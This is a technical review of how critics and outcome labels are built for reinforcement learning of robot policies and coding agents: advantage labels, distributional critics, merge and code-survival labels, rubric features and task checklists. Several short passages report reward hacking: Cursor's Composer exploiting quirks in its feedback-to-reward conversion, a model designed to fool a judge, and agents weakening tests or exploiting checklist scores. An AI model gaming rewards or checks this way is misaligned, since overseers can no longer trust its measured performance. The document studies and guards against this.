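RECAP estimates an action's advantage by adding the rewards from the next 50 steps to the change in the critic's prediction over those steps. This is one of the $k$-step estimates that GAE blends, with $k = 50$ and no discount. For example, with values measured in unscaled steps, suppose the critic predicts that 300 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts that 200 remain. The advantage is $-50 - 200 + 300 = +50$, because the robot did 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If the robot instead drops the portafilter and the critic predicts 420 remaining steps at the end of those 50,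 the advantage is −170. The advantage is zero when the robot progresses at the predicted pace.

RECAP trains the policy by imitation because PPO adjusts the probability of each action, and those probabilities are hard to calculate for π∗0.6. The model produces its movements by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a sequence of joint positions. RECAP compares each action's advantage with a threshold for the task and adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels. When the trained policy is used, its input always includes the positive label.

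Suppose the robot grasps the portafilter straight in 30% of the data and at an angle in the rest, and the critic labels 80% of the straight grasps positive but only 20% of the angled ones. Straight grasps then make up $0.24/(0.24 + 0.14)$, or 63%, of the positive examples. A policy that has learned the data well will therefore grasp straight about twice as often when given the positive label as in the full data, but it can't learn a grasp that the data doesn't contain.

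During fine-tuning, Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own actions counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they lowered that share to about 10%. When a person took over to correct the robot, the person's actions always counted as positive, whatever the critic predicted.

### How well π∗0.6 worked

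The tasks were folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. The final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour on espresso and on a varied set of laundry as the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. Success rates were above 90% on everything except the varied laundry. In a stricter test, the earlier model often folded a shirt with the collar facing down because of the shirt's starting position. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time.

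Two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised successes per hour by 50% for T-shirts and shorts. PPO and advantage-weighted imitation did much worse than RECAP when trained on the same data. Running the critic during training added only 5 to 10% to the training time.

These comparisons show that the whole method works, but not how much the critic's step-by-step judgements contribute. Measuring that would require replacing them with the episode's success or failure label, marking every action positive if the episode succeeded and negative if it failed.

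Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, ran this comparison on a simulated robot arm that moves a chess king between two named squares. They trained new policies on demonstrations plus the attempts of an earlier policy, once with 1,000 of each and once with 10,000. Neither the critic's labels nor the plain ones produced measurably better results than imitating the demonstrations alone. The policy did respond to the labels, succeeding 30% of the time with a positive advantage label, 24% with a negative one and 26% with none.

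A large critic trained for several passes over the data also memorised the episodes, which made its labels uninformative. If a critic has memorised that an episode ended in success at step 400, its prediction rises by exactly 50 over any 50 steps of that episode. In RECAP's advantage calculation, this rise cancels the penalty for those steps, so every action gets an advantage of zero. Kripner and Straka switched to a smaller critic and trained it for a single pass.

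Their result shows that adding a critic's labels to imitation is not enough by itself, but it doesn't refute RECAP. They left out RECAP's pretraining with advantage labels and used a simulated coach instead of human corrections. They also trained each model only once, and 1,000 test trials can't reliably detect a gain of two or three points.

### A fleet that learns while it works

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. Four tasks involved restocking groceries. The others, such as brewing tea and mixing a cocktail, took three to five minutes. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Training began offline with 652.5 hours of recorded data, about a third of it from failures, and continued online with about 60 robot-hours of new experience gathered in four hours.

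This critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, where an action is one second of movement. It learns by bootstrapping, which requires an estimate of the next state's value. Averaging over the recorded actions would make that estimate too low, because the data include many poor actions that an improved policy would avoid. The critic's errors are largest for actions nobody has tried, so taking the maximum over all possible actions would make the estimate too high.

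**Expectile regression** is a compromise. It fits a value $V(s)$ to the critic's scores for the recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \tau\,(Q - V)^2 & \text{if } Q \ge V \\ (1-\tau)\,(Q - V)^2 & \text{if } Q < V \end{cases}$$

Setting $\tau = 0.5$ gives the ordinary mean. Suppose the data contain two equally common actions in a state, with scores of 0.2 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, but setting $\tau = 0.9$ gives 0.74, which is close to the better action's score and still within the range of scores in the data.

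Wang and colleagues instead learn the whole distribution of scores, again in 201 bins, and use one of its quantiles as the value. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the score that 90% of the distribution falls at or below. They also lower $\tau$ when the distribution is spread out, so the targets are more conservative in states where the value is uncertain.

The paper describes this as preserving rare successes that an average would hide, but the distribution is over the critic's scores for different actions, not over possible returns. An action that leads to success half the time gets a score of 0.5, so if the robot always takes that action in a given state, the distribution for that state has a single peak at 0.5. The method can therefore pick out a rare good action but can't distinguish a risky action from a reliably mediocre one.

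The table gives average scores. For the long tasks, these are the average marks per step, with half marks for a small flaw or a single retry.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Imitation with human corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Expectile regression, offline | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Distribution with fixed $\tau$, offline | 0.91 | 0.77 |
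| Distribution with adaptive $\tau$, offline | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Expectile regression, online | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Distribution with adaptive $\tau$, online | 0.99 | 0.91 |

On the long tasks, the full method scored 0.79 offline and 0.91 online, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 for expectile regression. It is less clear that the distribution itself caused the improvement, because the version with fixed $\tau$ and expectile regression both averaged 0.84 over all eight tasks, and adapting $\tau$ raised the average to 0.88. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for the same lopsided loss and under ideal conditions, fitting the distribution first gives the same value as fitting a single number directly. The distribution may be useful mainly because its spread indicates how far to trust the estimate. They didn't test a fixed $\tau$ online, where the gap was largest, and report no margins of error for these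 scores.

The original RECAP system trained a separate policy for each task and usually included human corrections, so the RECAP row does not test that system either.

Bootstrapping also relaxes the assumption that failed episodes are bad throughout, because an early state can take its value from successful episodes that passed through similar states. In one failed attempt at making tea, the most likely value rose from about 0.5 to 0.6 and then stalled, while in a successful attempt it rose from about 0.4 to 1.

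### Learning from the actions too

An ordinary critic takes an action as input but learns only from the return. Swerdlow, Dong and Finn (2026), in *Generative Value Classifier*, use the action as a training signal as well. Their critic learns how likely each return is in a state, $p(z \mid s)$, and how likely each action is given the return, $p(a \mid s, z)$. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$p(z \mid s, a) \propto p(a \mid s, z)\, p(z \mid s)$$

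Suppose attempts from a state succeed half the time, and a straight grasp occurs in 40% of the successes and 10% of the failures. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success after a straight grasp is $0.5 \times 0.4 / (0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1)$, or 80%. TPPO's critic for language models also uses Bayes' rule, but it never learns to predict the actions. The robot critic has to model every joint movement in the data, which gives it much more to learn from than one return.

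The action probabilities come from flow-matching errors and are only approximate, so Swerdlow and colleagues add a squared-error term that pulls the average predicted return toward the usual bootstrapped target. Without this term, success stayed below 10% on all three tasks they tried.

One of the simulated tests was Tool Hang, in which a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench from it, receiving a reward of −1 at each step until it succeeds. The method with the new critic reached about 85% success within 500,000 training steps. A method with the same training recipe but an ordinary critic reached only about 50% after a million. On three easier tasks, both methods eventually succeeded.

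The next table shows average success after training on fixed data from OGBench, a set of simulated control tasks. The ordinary-critic baseline proposes and chooses actions in the same way as the new method. Value Flows is a recent critic that predicts the full distribution of returns.

| Tasks | Ordinary critic | Value Flows | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| Puzzle, 3×3 | 97% | 21% | 98% |
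| Puzzle, 4×4 | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| Puzzle, 4×5 | 17% | 13% | 18% |
| Puzzle, 4×6 | 5% | 4% | 10% |
| Two cubes | 66% | 69% | 65% |
| Three cubes | 6% | 14% | 10% |

Predicting a distribution does not guarantee a good critic. Value Flows trailed the ordinary critic on all four puzzles, and C51, an early categorical critic, averaged 6% or less in every row. In a separate comparison on six tasks, the new critic averaged 67.1% success after offline training, compared with 45.4% for the ordinary one. Further online training raised these averages to 98.9% and 88.7%, roughly halving the new critic's lead.

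Removing the action loss on Tool Hang cut success from about 85% to between 45% and 50%. Training the critic to predict actions without linking them to returns gave about 70%, so roughly half the benefit came simply from modelling the actions. On an easier task, removing the loss made almost no difference to final success. Each update took 15.6 milliseconds, about as long as Value Flows and five to nine times as long as the simplest critics, with networks far smaller than π∗0.6's.

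## Turning real-world events into outcome labels

Developers of a coding agent with thousands of users have to infer success from events that happen anyway, because nobody watches each attempt and marks it a success or a failure, as a person can with a robot. Most of these events come from version control, the system that records how a project's code changes. A **commit** is a saved set of changes with its own identifier. A **pull request** is a proposal to add one or more commits to the project's main version. Other developers can review it, and a maintainer either merges it or closes it unmerged.

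Wang and colleagues, who built the rubric-supervised critic for the OpenHands agent, start from pull requests, whose outcomes are public. They trace each pull request to its commits, and each commit to the part of the conversation that produced it.

### Cutting conversations into segments

A conversation with a real user can go on indefinitely while the user corrects the agent, adds requirements or moves on to something else, so a single label would cover both good and bad work. Wang and colleagues divide each conversation into **segments**, which run from a user's request to the command the agent uses to signal that it has finished. The user's next message begins a new segment, and the average conversation contains about four. A benchmark attempt has one request and one result, so it is a single segment, and a critic can train on both kinds of data in the same format.

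The raw logs don't mark where segments begin, so a program sorts the logged model calls by time and starts a new segment when the retained history or the agent's set of tools changes. The history might change because the agent has condensed a long conversation, and the tools might change after an upgrade. These rules could split one long task in two if the agent condenses its history partway through.

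### Tracing commits to segments

The program next searches the output of the agent's commands for signs that the agent created a commit, such as the message that Git, the version-control program, prints when it saves one. A commit's identifying code alone isn't enough, because the agent may only have been reading the project's history. If the program finds good evidence that the agent created a commit, it looks for that commit's code in the pull request's list of commits.

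When the evidence is ambiguous, Wang and colleagues leave the segment without a survival label, because a wrong link would give it credit or blame for someone else's code. Suppose that wrong links flip a share $e$ of success labels at random. Work with a true success rate of $p$ then has an average label of

$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If $e$ is 0.2, work that succeeds 90% of the time has an average label of 0.74, and work that succeeds 10% of the time has an average of 0.26. More data of the same kind won't restore the original gap. The better work still gets the higher average, so random errors are less harmful than errors that favour one kind of work over another. Leaving out ambiguous cases reduces random errors, but it can introduce bias if the clear cases are unusual.

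### Two labels for the same work

The simpler outcome proxy is the **merge label**, which is 1 if the maintainer merged the pull request and 0 otherwise. Every segment linked to the pull request gets the same label.

**Code survival** gives each segment its own score. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of commits traced to segment $s_i$, then

$$\text{survival}(s_i) = \frac{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \text{lines of } c \text{ in the final merged change}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \text{lines written in } c}$$

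The count includes added and modified lines. A line survives if the merged change contains the same text in the same file with the same type of change.

Suppose a user asks an agent to build a page that lists a shop's orders. In the first segment, the agent writes 100 lines, and the user later rewrites ten of them by hand. In the second, the user asks for a faster page, and the agent adds 60 lines that store a copy of the orders. The user complains that the copy is out of date, and in the third segment the agent replaces all 60 lines with a 40-line database query. The maintainer merges the result.

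| Segment | Lines written | Lines in merged change | Merge label | Code survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build the page | 100 | 90 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2. Store a copy of the orders | 60 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Replace it with a query | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

A critic trained on the merge labels would learn to score the faulty second segment as highly as the work that replaced it. Labels based on code survival score the faulty segment lower and give the first segment partial credit.

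### Few labels, and an unusual sample

Of the 151,837 segments, only 9,750 (about 6%) have a merge label and 5,349 have a survival label, so at least 4,401 have a merge label but no survival label. Some of these probably contributed no code, because the agent only ran tests or answered a question, but they still get credit for the merge. There are also fewer independent outcomes than labels. The 1,547 segments in the test set come from 386 conversations, so many of them must share a maintainer's merge decision with other segments from the same conversation.

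The labelled segments aren't a random sample either. A segment gets a survival label only if it produced a commit that the program can trace, and much of what people ask agents to do never produces one. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18.2% of prompts). In a quarter of the sessions, the developer wrote all the committed code. A critic for this kind of work has almost no survival labels to learn from.

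Developers can also discard failed work before committing it. In the same sessions, only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit, and developers deleted about 30%. Wang and colleagues measure code survival from the commit onward, which excludes these deletions. If a user discards all the agent's code in a segment before committing any, the segment gets no label, although a survival score of 0 would describe it better. The labels may therefore underrepresent the worst failures. At least 69% of the survival labels are exactly 1, which fits this explanation but could also mean that the agent usually did well.

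Wang and colleagues drew their test set from segments with known outcomes, so a critic's score on it doesn't show how accurate the critic is on the 94% of segments without them. They do train on those segments, using rubric features, which a language model can mark from the record of the work alone.

### When a merge says little about the code

A closed pull request is weak evidence that the agent failed. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests by coding agents. Only 36% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as code that didn't pass the tests. Another 31% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going inactive, and 33% showed no reason.

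Pull requests are often rejected because no reviewer was available. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests and found that 38% had received no meaningful human review. The Stale Bot, a program described in *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026), marks a pull request as stale after 60 days of inactivity and closes it after seven more. A critic's training data could then contain a failure label that no person decided on and that arrived 67 days after the last activity.

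A merge can also be a misleading label, because people sometimes repair the agent's work before merging it. Reviewers had added commits to 7.7% of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read. For GitHub Copilot, it was 16 out of 49. These repairs mostly concerned missing tests, build settings and project conventions, and seldom the code's main function. In another 7.7%, the agent revised its code after a reviewer's comments. A merge label would give full credit to both the first version and the revised one.

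Some of these errors resemble the random flips in the formula above, but others depend on the type of task. Ehsani and colleagues found that maintainers merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. A critic could therefore reduce its training loss by learning to recognise documentation. When used to choose training examples from many tasks, it might then select easy documentation work over a good bug fix. Choices between attempts at the same task wouldn't be affected, since the task type would shift all their scores equally.

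Both studies used public pull requests from fairly popular open-source projects. The rates may differ for OpenHands users, who guide the agent through a conversation and often know the project's maintainers or are maintainers themselves.

### Lines that survive for the wrong reasons

Wang and colleagues suggest that code survival depends less on reviewers' availability and people's later edits than merging does. Reviewers can still affect code survival, since it compares each segment with the final merged change. A user's edits no longer give the agent undeserved credit, but they can now take away credit it deserves. If a user renames a variable that appears on every line of a correct function, or moves the function to another file, none of those lines will match the merged text. A segment in which the agent only deletes obsolete code has no added or modified lines to count, however useful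 the deletion was.

Users also change their minds. In the shop example, the user might have asked for the stored copy, received it, and then decided on a different design. Survival would still be 0. A language model classified most of the sessions in *SWE-chat* and labeled 8.0% of them as ones where the user changed goals. The rate was 4.6% in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, a style known as vibe coding.

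The opposite error is bad code that nobody removes. In vibe coding, 65.0% of the code reached a commit, compared with 55.9% when the developer and agent both wrote part of it. But an automatic security scanner found that vibe coding introduced about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities per committed line as joint work. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher commit rate may mean that the agent did better work or that users checked it less. If users checked it less, a critic trained on whether code survives would learn to assign higher values to code that received less scrutiny.

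Problems can last well beyond the merge. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran code-checking tools on the code before and after about 302,600 commits by AI assistants, then tracked the problems those commits had introduced. Of 464,900 tracked problems, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. Most of the problems they found were minor style or maintainability issues. But in one case an agent passed an undefined variable, which crashed the function whenever it ran, and the maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Such a line can survive intact to the merge, and the later repair doesn't change its label.

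Tracking code for longer would catch some of these repairs, but it introduces new choices about what to measure. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 merged lines, some written by agents and some by people. Whether code from the agent Devin appeared to change sooner than human code depended on how they traced a line through later edits and whether they counted lines or whole pull requests. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's code changing sooner. Only three did when they accounted for one commit often changing many lines in the same project. A longer follow-up period would also delay the label and add more edits unrelated to the quality of the original work.

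### Cursor's faster signals

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, so it can see what users do with the agent's edits without waiting for a pull request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In a test on real users, the rate at which edits stayed in the codebase was 2.28% higher with the updated model than with its predecessor, and the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages was 3.13% lower. The post gives no margins of error.

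Cursor uses similar signals to test changes to the software around its models. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) defines a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. A language model also reads the user's replies, counting a move to the next feature as a good sign and a pasted error report as a bad one. These tests compare two versions on similar groups of users, so a bias that affects both equally mostly cancels, but it doesn't cancel for a critic that learns from individual labels.

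Replies can supply far more labels than merges do. In *SWE-chat*, users objected to the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) used such feedback to label the agent's response to each request as positive, neutral or negative, giving roughly one label per segment. A reply can also show whether an explanation helped, even if no code changed. Silence is harder to interpret, because a user who says nothing may be satisfied or may have given up.

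All these signals partly measure the user. In a study reported by Cursor, developers accepted agents' code about 6% more often for each standard deviation of extra experience. The same edit could therefore get different labels depending on who received it. More experienced developers may also write better requests, so some of the difference could come from better work by the agent.

The biggest difference from merge labels is how quickly the feedback arrives. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Cursor could release an updated model every five hours. Nearly all the feedback therefore concerned the current policy or a very recent one. The signal was still noisy enough to require large batches, and Composer learned to exploit some quirks in how Cursor turned the feedback into a reward. Feedback collected within an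 hour also misses a bug that appears a week later.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will return only every few hours and judge a finished result. By the earlier formula, the measured gap between good and bad work shrinks to 0.4 of its true size if 70% of labels are correct, but only to 0.8 if 90% are. Detecting a given difference takes about four times as many labels at 70% accuracy, so feedback that is 90% correct could be roughly four times rarer and still be as useful for judging whole attempts. Assigning credit within an attempt would be harder, because each label would have to cover several hours of actions.

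## Adding rubric labels where outcomes are missing

Even with clearer feedback, most segments in the OpenHands data would still have no outcome label. But the record of every segment shows how the agent worked, including whether it ran tests or kept repeating a failing command. Wang and colleagues, who built the OpenHands critic, had a language model mark such behaviours in every segment. They then trained the critic to predict both these marks and success.

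### The 24 Critic Rubrics

To find useful features, Wang and colleagues sampled real conversations and attempts at SWE-Gym, a set of coding tasks with automatic tests. They asked two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which behaviours distinguished the successes from the failures. Experts merged overlapping suggestions, split those that were too broad, and tightened the definitions. They repeated this until the list settled at 24 **rubric features**, called Critic Rubrics.

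Thirteen features cover the agent's own behaviour, such as misunderstanding the user, skipping reasonable tests, leaving work incomplete, or repeating the same failed action at least three times. Nine cover the user's reply after the agent has finished, including the user's overall sentiment and whether the user corrects the agent, complains, or asks it to undo its work. The other two cover infrastructure and separate outside faults, such as a network failure, from those the agent caused, such as filling the disk with log files.

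Some of the distinctions are subtle. If the agent sorts a list in the wrong order, the user's reply pointing this out counts as a correction, because the agent understood the goal but got a detail wrong. If the user wanted a summary and the agent rewrote the document, the agent misunderstood the goal.

The annotator, o3, reads the segment and the user's next message, if there is one, and must support each mark with specific evidence. It is instructed to mark a feature absent when unsure. It never sees whether the pull request succeeded or how much code survived, since knowing this could bias its search for faults. The user's reply can still reveal the outcome, because a request to delete the new code nearly guarantees that the code won't survive.

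### One loss for two kinds of label

The critic is a 4-billion-parameter language model with an added layer that outputs a probability for each rubric feature and a probability of success. Its input is the segment, which ends before the user replies, so the critic must predict the user's reaction for the follow-up features. It reads at most 64,000 tokens and drops the oldest text from longer segments. More than a tenth of segments exceed this limit, and in those the critic may not see the user's original request.

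Wang and colleagues describe the training objective in words. One way to formalise it is to use a mask $m$, which is 1 where a label exists and 0 where it is missing:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{24} m_{ik}\,\ell(\hat{r}_{ik}, r_{ik}) \;+\; \alpha\, m_i\,\ell(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$$

For segment $i$, $r_{ik}$ is the annotator's mark for feature $k$, $y_i$ is the success label, and hats denote the critic's predictions. The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the critic gave to the correct label. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much success counts relative to the rubrics.

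In the earlier shop example, an agent stored a copy of the orders and the user complained that it was out of date. None of the code survived, so the success label is 0. In another segment, the agent wrote a script, the user never replied, and no commit followed. The table shows the loss for three rubric features and success, with $\alpha = 1$ and invented predictions.

| Label | Stored copy: prediction, label | Loss | Script: prediction, label | Loss |
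|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient testing | 0.7, present | 0.36 | 0.5, present | 0.69 |
| Unrequested features | 0.2, absent | 0.22 | 0.1, absent | 0.11 |
| User corrects the agent | 0.4, present | 0.92 | 0.3, missing | 0 |
| Success | 0.7, failure | 1.20 | 0.6, missing | 0 |
| Total | | 2.70 | | 0.80 |

The script still contributes to training, but it neither raises nor lowers the critic's success prediction directly.

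In the main version of the critic, a segment counts as a success only if all its traced lines survive, so the first segment in the shop example, where 90% survived, would be a failure. The training set contains 4,266 survival labels. Fifteen rubric features apply to every segment, with or without a reply, so the same 150,290 segments provide about 2.25 million rubric labels. Wang and colleagues also added 4,238 attempts at SWE-Gym tasks, so about half of the success labels in training come from automatic tests.

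### Why unlabelled segments can help

All the critic's outputs share one network, which turns a segment into an internal summary $h$. The success prediction is $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where only the success output uses $w$ and $b$. Rubric labels don't train $w$ or $b$, but they do change how the network computes $h$. If rubric labels on thousands of segments without outcomes have already trained the network to detect whether the agent ran tests and what those tests printed, a few thousand success labels may be enough to learn how strongly this information predicts success.

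The rubrics don't have to be good measures of success for this to work. If testing is irrelevant, training can set the corresponding weights in $w$ near zero. But learning to predict irrelevant features can crowd out useful ones. Adding rubrics raised the critic's AUC from 0.65 to 0.69 on code survival but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.58 on merges.

### When rubrics can stand in for the outcome

A developer might instead judge a new version of an agent by its rubric marks alone, but this requires much stronger assumptions. Economists face the same problem when they want to know a programme's long-term effect but have only early results. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) work out when early measurements can replace the late outcome.

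Let $S$ be the early measurements (here, rubric marks), $X$ what was known beforehand (such as the type of task), and $Y$ the outcome. The **surrogate index** is the expected outcome given the other two, estimated from data in which the outcome is known:

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s,\, X = x]$$

The estimated effect of a new version is the difference between its average index and the old version's. It equals the true effect on the outcome under three conditions:

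- **Unconfoundedness:** users receive the old or new version at random, or as good as random given $X$.
- **Surrogacy:** once $S$ and $X$ are known, which version did the work carries no further information about $Y$.
- **Comparability:** the relation between marks and outcomes is the same in the labelled data as in the segments being judged.

Suppose that work with adequate tests survives 80% of the time and work without them 60%. If a new version raises the share of adequately tested work from 50% to 90%, the index predicts that survival will rise by 8 percentage points. But if the extra tests check nothing and the annotator still labels them adequate, the true effect could be zero. Surrogacy has then failed, because work with the same label is less likely to survive when it comes from the new version. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisements. Clicks may predict purchases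 when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product.

The method can work well when the conditions roughly hold. Athey and colleagues tested it on a randomised trial of job training in Riverside, California, where the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They used data from three other places to build an index based on employment, earnings and welfare receipt. With only the first six quarters of Riverside data, the index gave an effect of 6.1 points. The average effect during those six quarters was 11.7 points, higher than the nine-year average because the early gains faded. With only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of early measurements.

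For coding agents, comparability is doubtful because only segments that happened to produce traceable commits have survival labels. Surrogacy can't be checked if the new version has no recorded outcomes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) therefore collects a small set of trusted labels for each model being evaluated and tests whether a language-model judge's scores still match those labels. With trusted labels for 5% of the data, the method ranked pairs of models correctly 99% of the time. The check also flagged a model designed to fool the judge.

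The OpenHands critic's success output is trained on outcomes, so the critic doesn't rely on surrogacy. It still needs something like comparability when it scores segments that differ from those with outcome labels.

### Testing the rubrics against outcomes

Wang and colleagues checked whether each feature goes with failure by calculating the difference in success rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{success} \mid \text{feature present}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{feature absent})$$

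The table gives $\Delta$ for selected features. A value of −0.21 means the success rate was 21 percentage points lower when the feature was present. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for testing many features.

| Feature | Production | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | +0.01 | −0.21* | −0.21* |
| Insufficient testing | −0.01 | −0.21* | −0.14* |
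| Insufficient debugging | +0.02 | −0.18* | −0.15* |
| Insufficient analysis | −0.04* | −0.15* | −0.15* |
| Misunderstood intention | −0.05* | −0.25* | −0.16* |
| Repeated failed actions | +0.06* | −0.20* | −0.19* |
| File management errors | +0.06* | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Unrequested features | +0.04* | −0.02 | −0.05* |
| User asks to undo work | −0.13* | – | – |

On the benchmarks, the first six failures lower success by 14 to 25 points. SWE-Gym is a weaker test because the researchers used SWE-Gym attempts to develop the features, but SWE-bench shows the same pattern.

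In production, most of the effects are close to zero. Three of the six core failures have positive effects, meaning they are associated with more success, although Wang and colleagues write that the same problems "generally remain negatively associated with success". Eight of the 13 features of agent behaviour have positive effects. Six of the 13 effects are statistically significant, of which four are positive and two are negative. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes the rubrics as predictive of real outcomes, which is true of a few features but not of the set as a whole.

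Wang and colleagues hide this disagreement when they pool the significance tests across data sets, because their method ignores the direction of each effect. Incomplete implementation gets a highly significant pooled result even though all the evidence comes from the benchmarks.

Random errors in the outcome labels can't explain all of this difference. The earlier formula for randomly flipped labels implies that 48% of the labels would have to be wrong, which is close to chance, to reduce the effect of insufficient testing from −0.21 to −0.01. Random errors also can't turn a negative effect into a positive one.

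Missing labels could make repeated failed actions appear to help. Suppose that users discard the work before any commit in 60 of 100 segments with such repetition, which leaves those segments unlabeled, and that 32 of the other 40 succeed. Among 100 segments without repetition, users discard 20, and 60 of the remaining 80 succeed. If discarded work counts as failure, the success rates are 32% with repetition and 60% without it, but among labeled segments they are 80% and 75%. Follow-up requests are another possible cause. Incomplete work fails a benchmark, but a real user can ask the agent to finish it in the next segment, and the original lines may all survive.

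The clearest production result is partly circular, because less code is likely to survive when a user asks the agent to remove it. The −0.13 may therefore reflect the agent carrying out the request. The feature is based on 193 segments and can be observed only after the user replies.

The rubrics therefore capture behaviour that matters for passing tests, but the production data don't establish that they capture real failure. Either the behaviours matter less when a user is there to correct them, or merges and code survival leave much of the harm unmeasured. In both cases, the total rubric score would be a poor substitute for the outcome in production. Using the rubric labels as additional training targets is easier to defend.

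### A fast copy of the annotator

The critic predicts the annotator's marks fairly well on segments not used in training. Its mean AUC is 0.78 over the 15 features for which Wang and colleagues give results, none of which concern the user's reply. The AUC is highest for repeated failed actions (0.94), which leave an obvious trace, and is 0.81 for insufficient testing. It is only 0.70 for ignored instructions, which the annotator marked in 40% of segments.

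These figures measure agreement with o3, not with human experts. If o3 wrongly marked every short segment as poorly tested, a critic could learn that rule and score an AUC of 1. Wang and colleagues state that the test shows consistency rather than human-verified correctness.

The critic's advantage over o3 is speed. In a test on ten segments, o3 took an average of 17 seconds to mark all the features, while the critic took 1.1 seconds. Scoring eight attempts one after another would take over two minutes with o3 and about nine seconds with the critic. According to OpenHands, the released version has 25 rubric outputs, one more than the paper describes.

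### Checklists written for each task

A fixed feature such as "incomplete implementation" applies to any task, but it doesn't specify what a complete solution would contain. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a new checklist for each bug. The model first explores the code by searching files and running commands. It then writes yes-or-no criteria for whether the edits are confined to the right places, meet the stated requirements, are free of cheating (such as weakening a test) and should run correctly.

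Each criterion has a weight $w_i$ of 1, 2 or 3. A second model reads a proposed patch and gives each criterion a score $s_i$ of 1 or 0, without running any code. The patch's score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If a checklist has three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1, and the patch fails only the second, it scores $4/6$, or 0.67.

Raghavendra and colleagues had two small models make 16 attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and compared ways of choosing one attempt per problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists, and GPT-5 applied them.

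| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by a model | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by a model | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Direct judgement of each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist for the task | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist scores highest in both columns, although each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Part of its lead comes from exploring the code. When the model wrote checklists from the bug report alone, scores fell by 4.0 points for the first model, which erased the checklist's lead over direct judgement, and by 1.4 points for the second.

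Checklist scores also distinguished patches that pass the hidden tests from those that fail, with an AUC of 0.886. Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7. One of these was for a plotting library that crashed because a function received no renderer, the object that does the drawing. The patch returned a box of size zero, which stopped the crash without fixing its cause. GPT-5 reviewed such disagreements on a sample of 100 problems and judged 54% of the checklist's objections useful and the rest redundant, too prescriptive or wrong.

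Writing and applying a checklist cost $0.29 per problem for 16 attempts, compared with $0.52 for model-written tests. Raghavendra and colleagues tested the checklists only for choosing patches. They note that an agent trained on the scores might learn to exploit them.

### Scoring attempts before they end

A language model can also use checklists to judge unfinished attempts, which could help an agent avoid completing bad ones. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Contextual Early Reward (CER). The agent produces eight partial attempts of 20 steps. A language model compares them, writes one set of weighted criteria for the whole group, and uses it to score every attempt. The agent continues from the best few, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The agent then finishes the attempt with the highest score.

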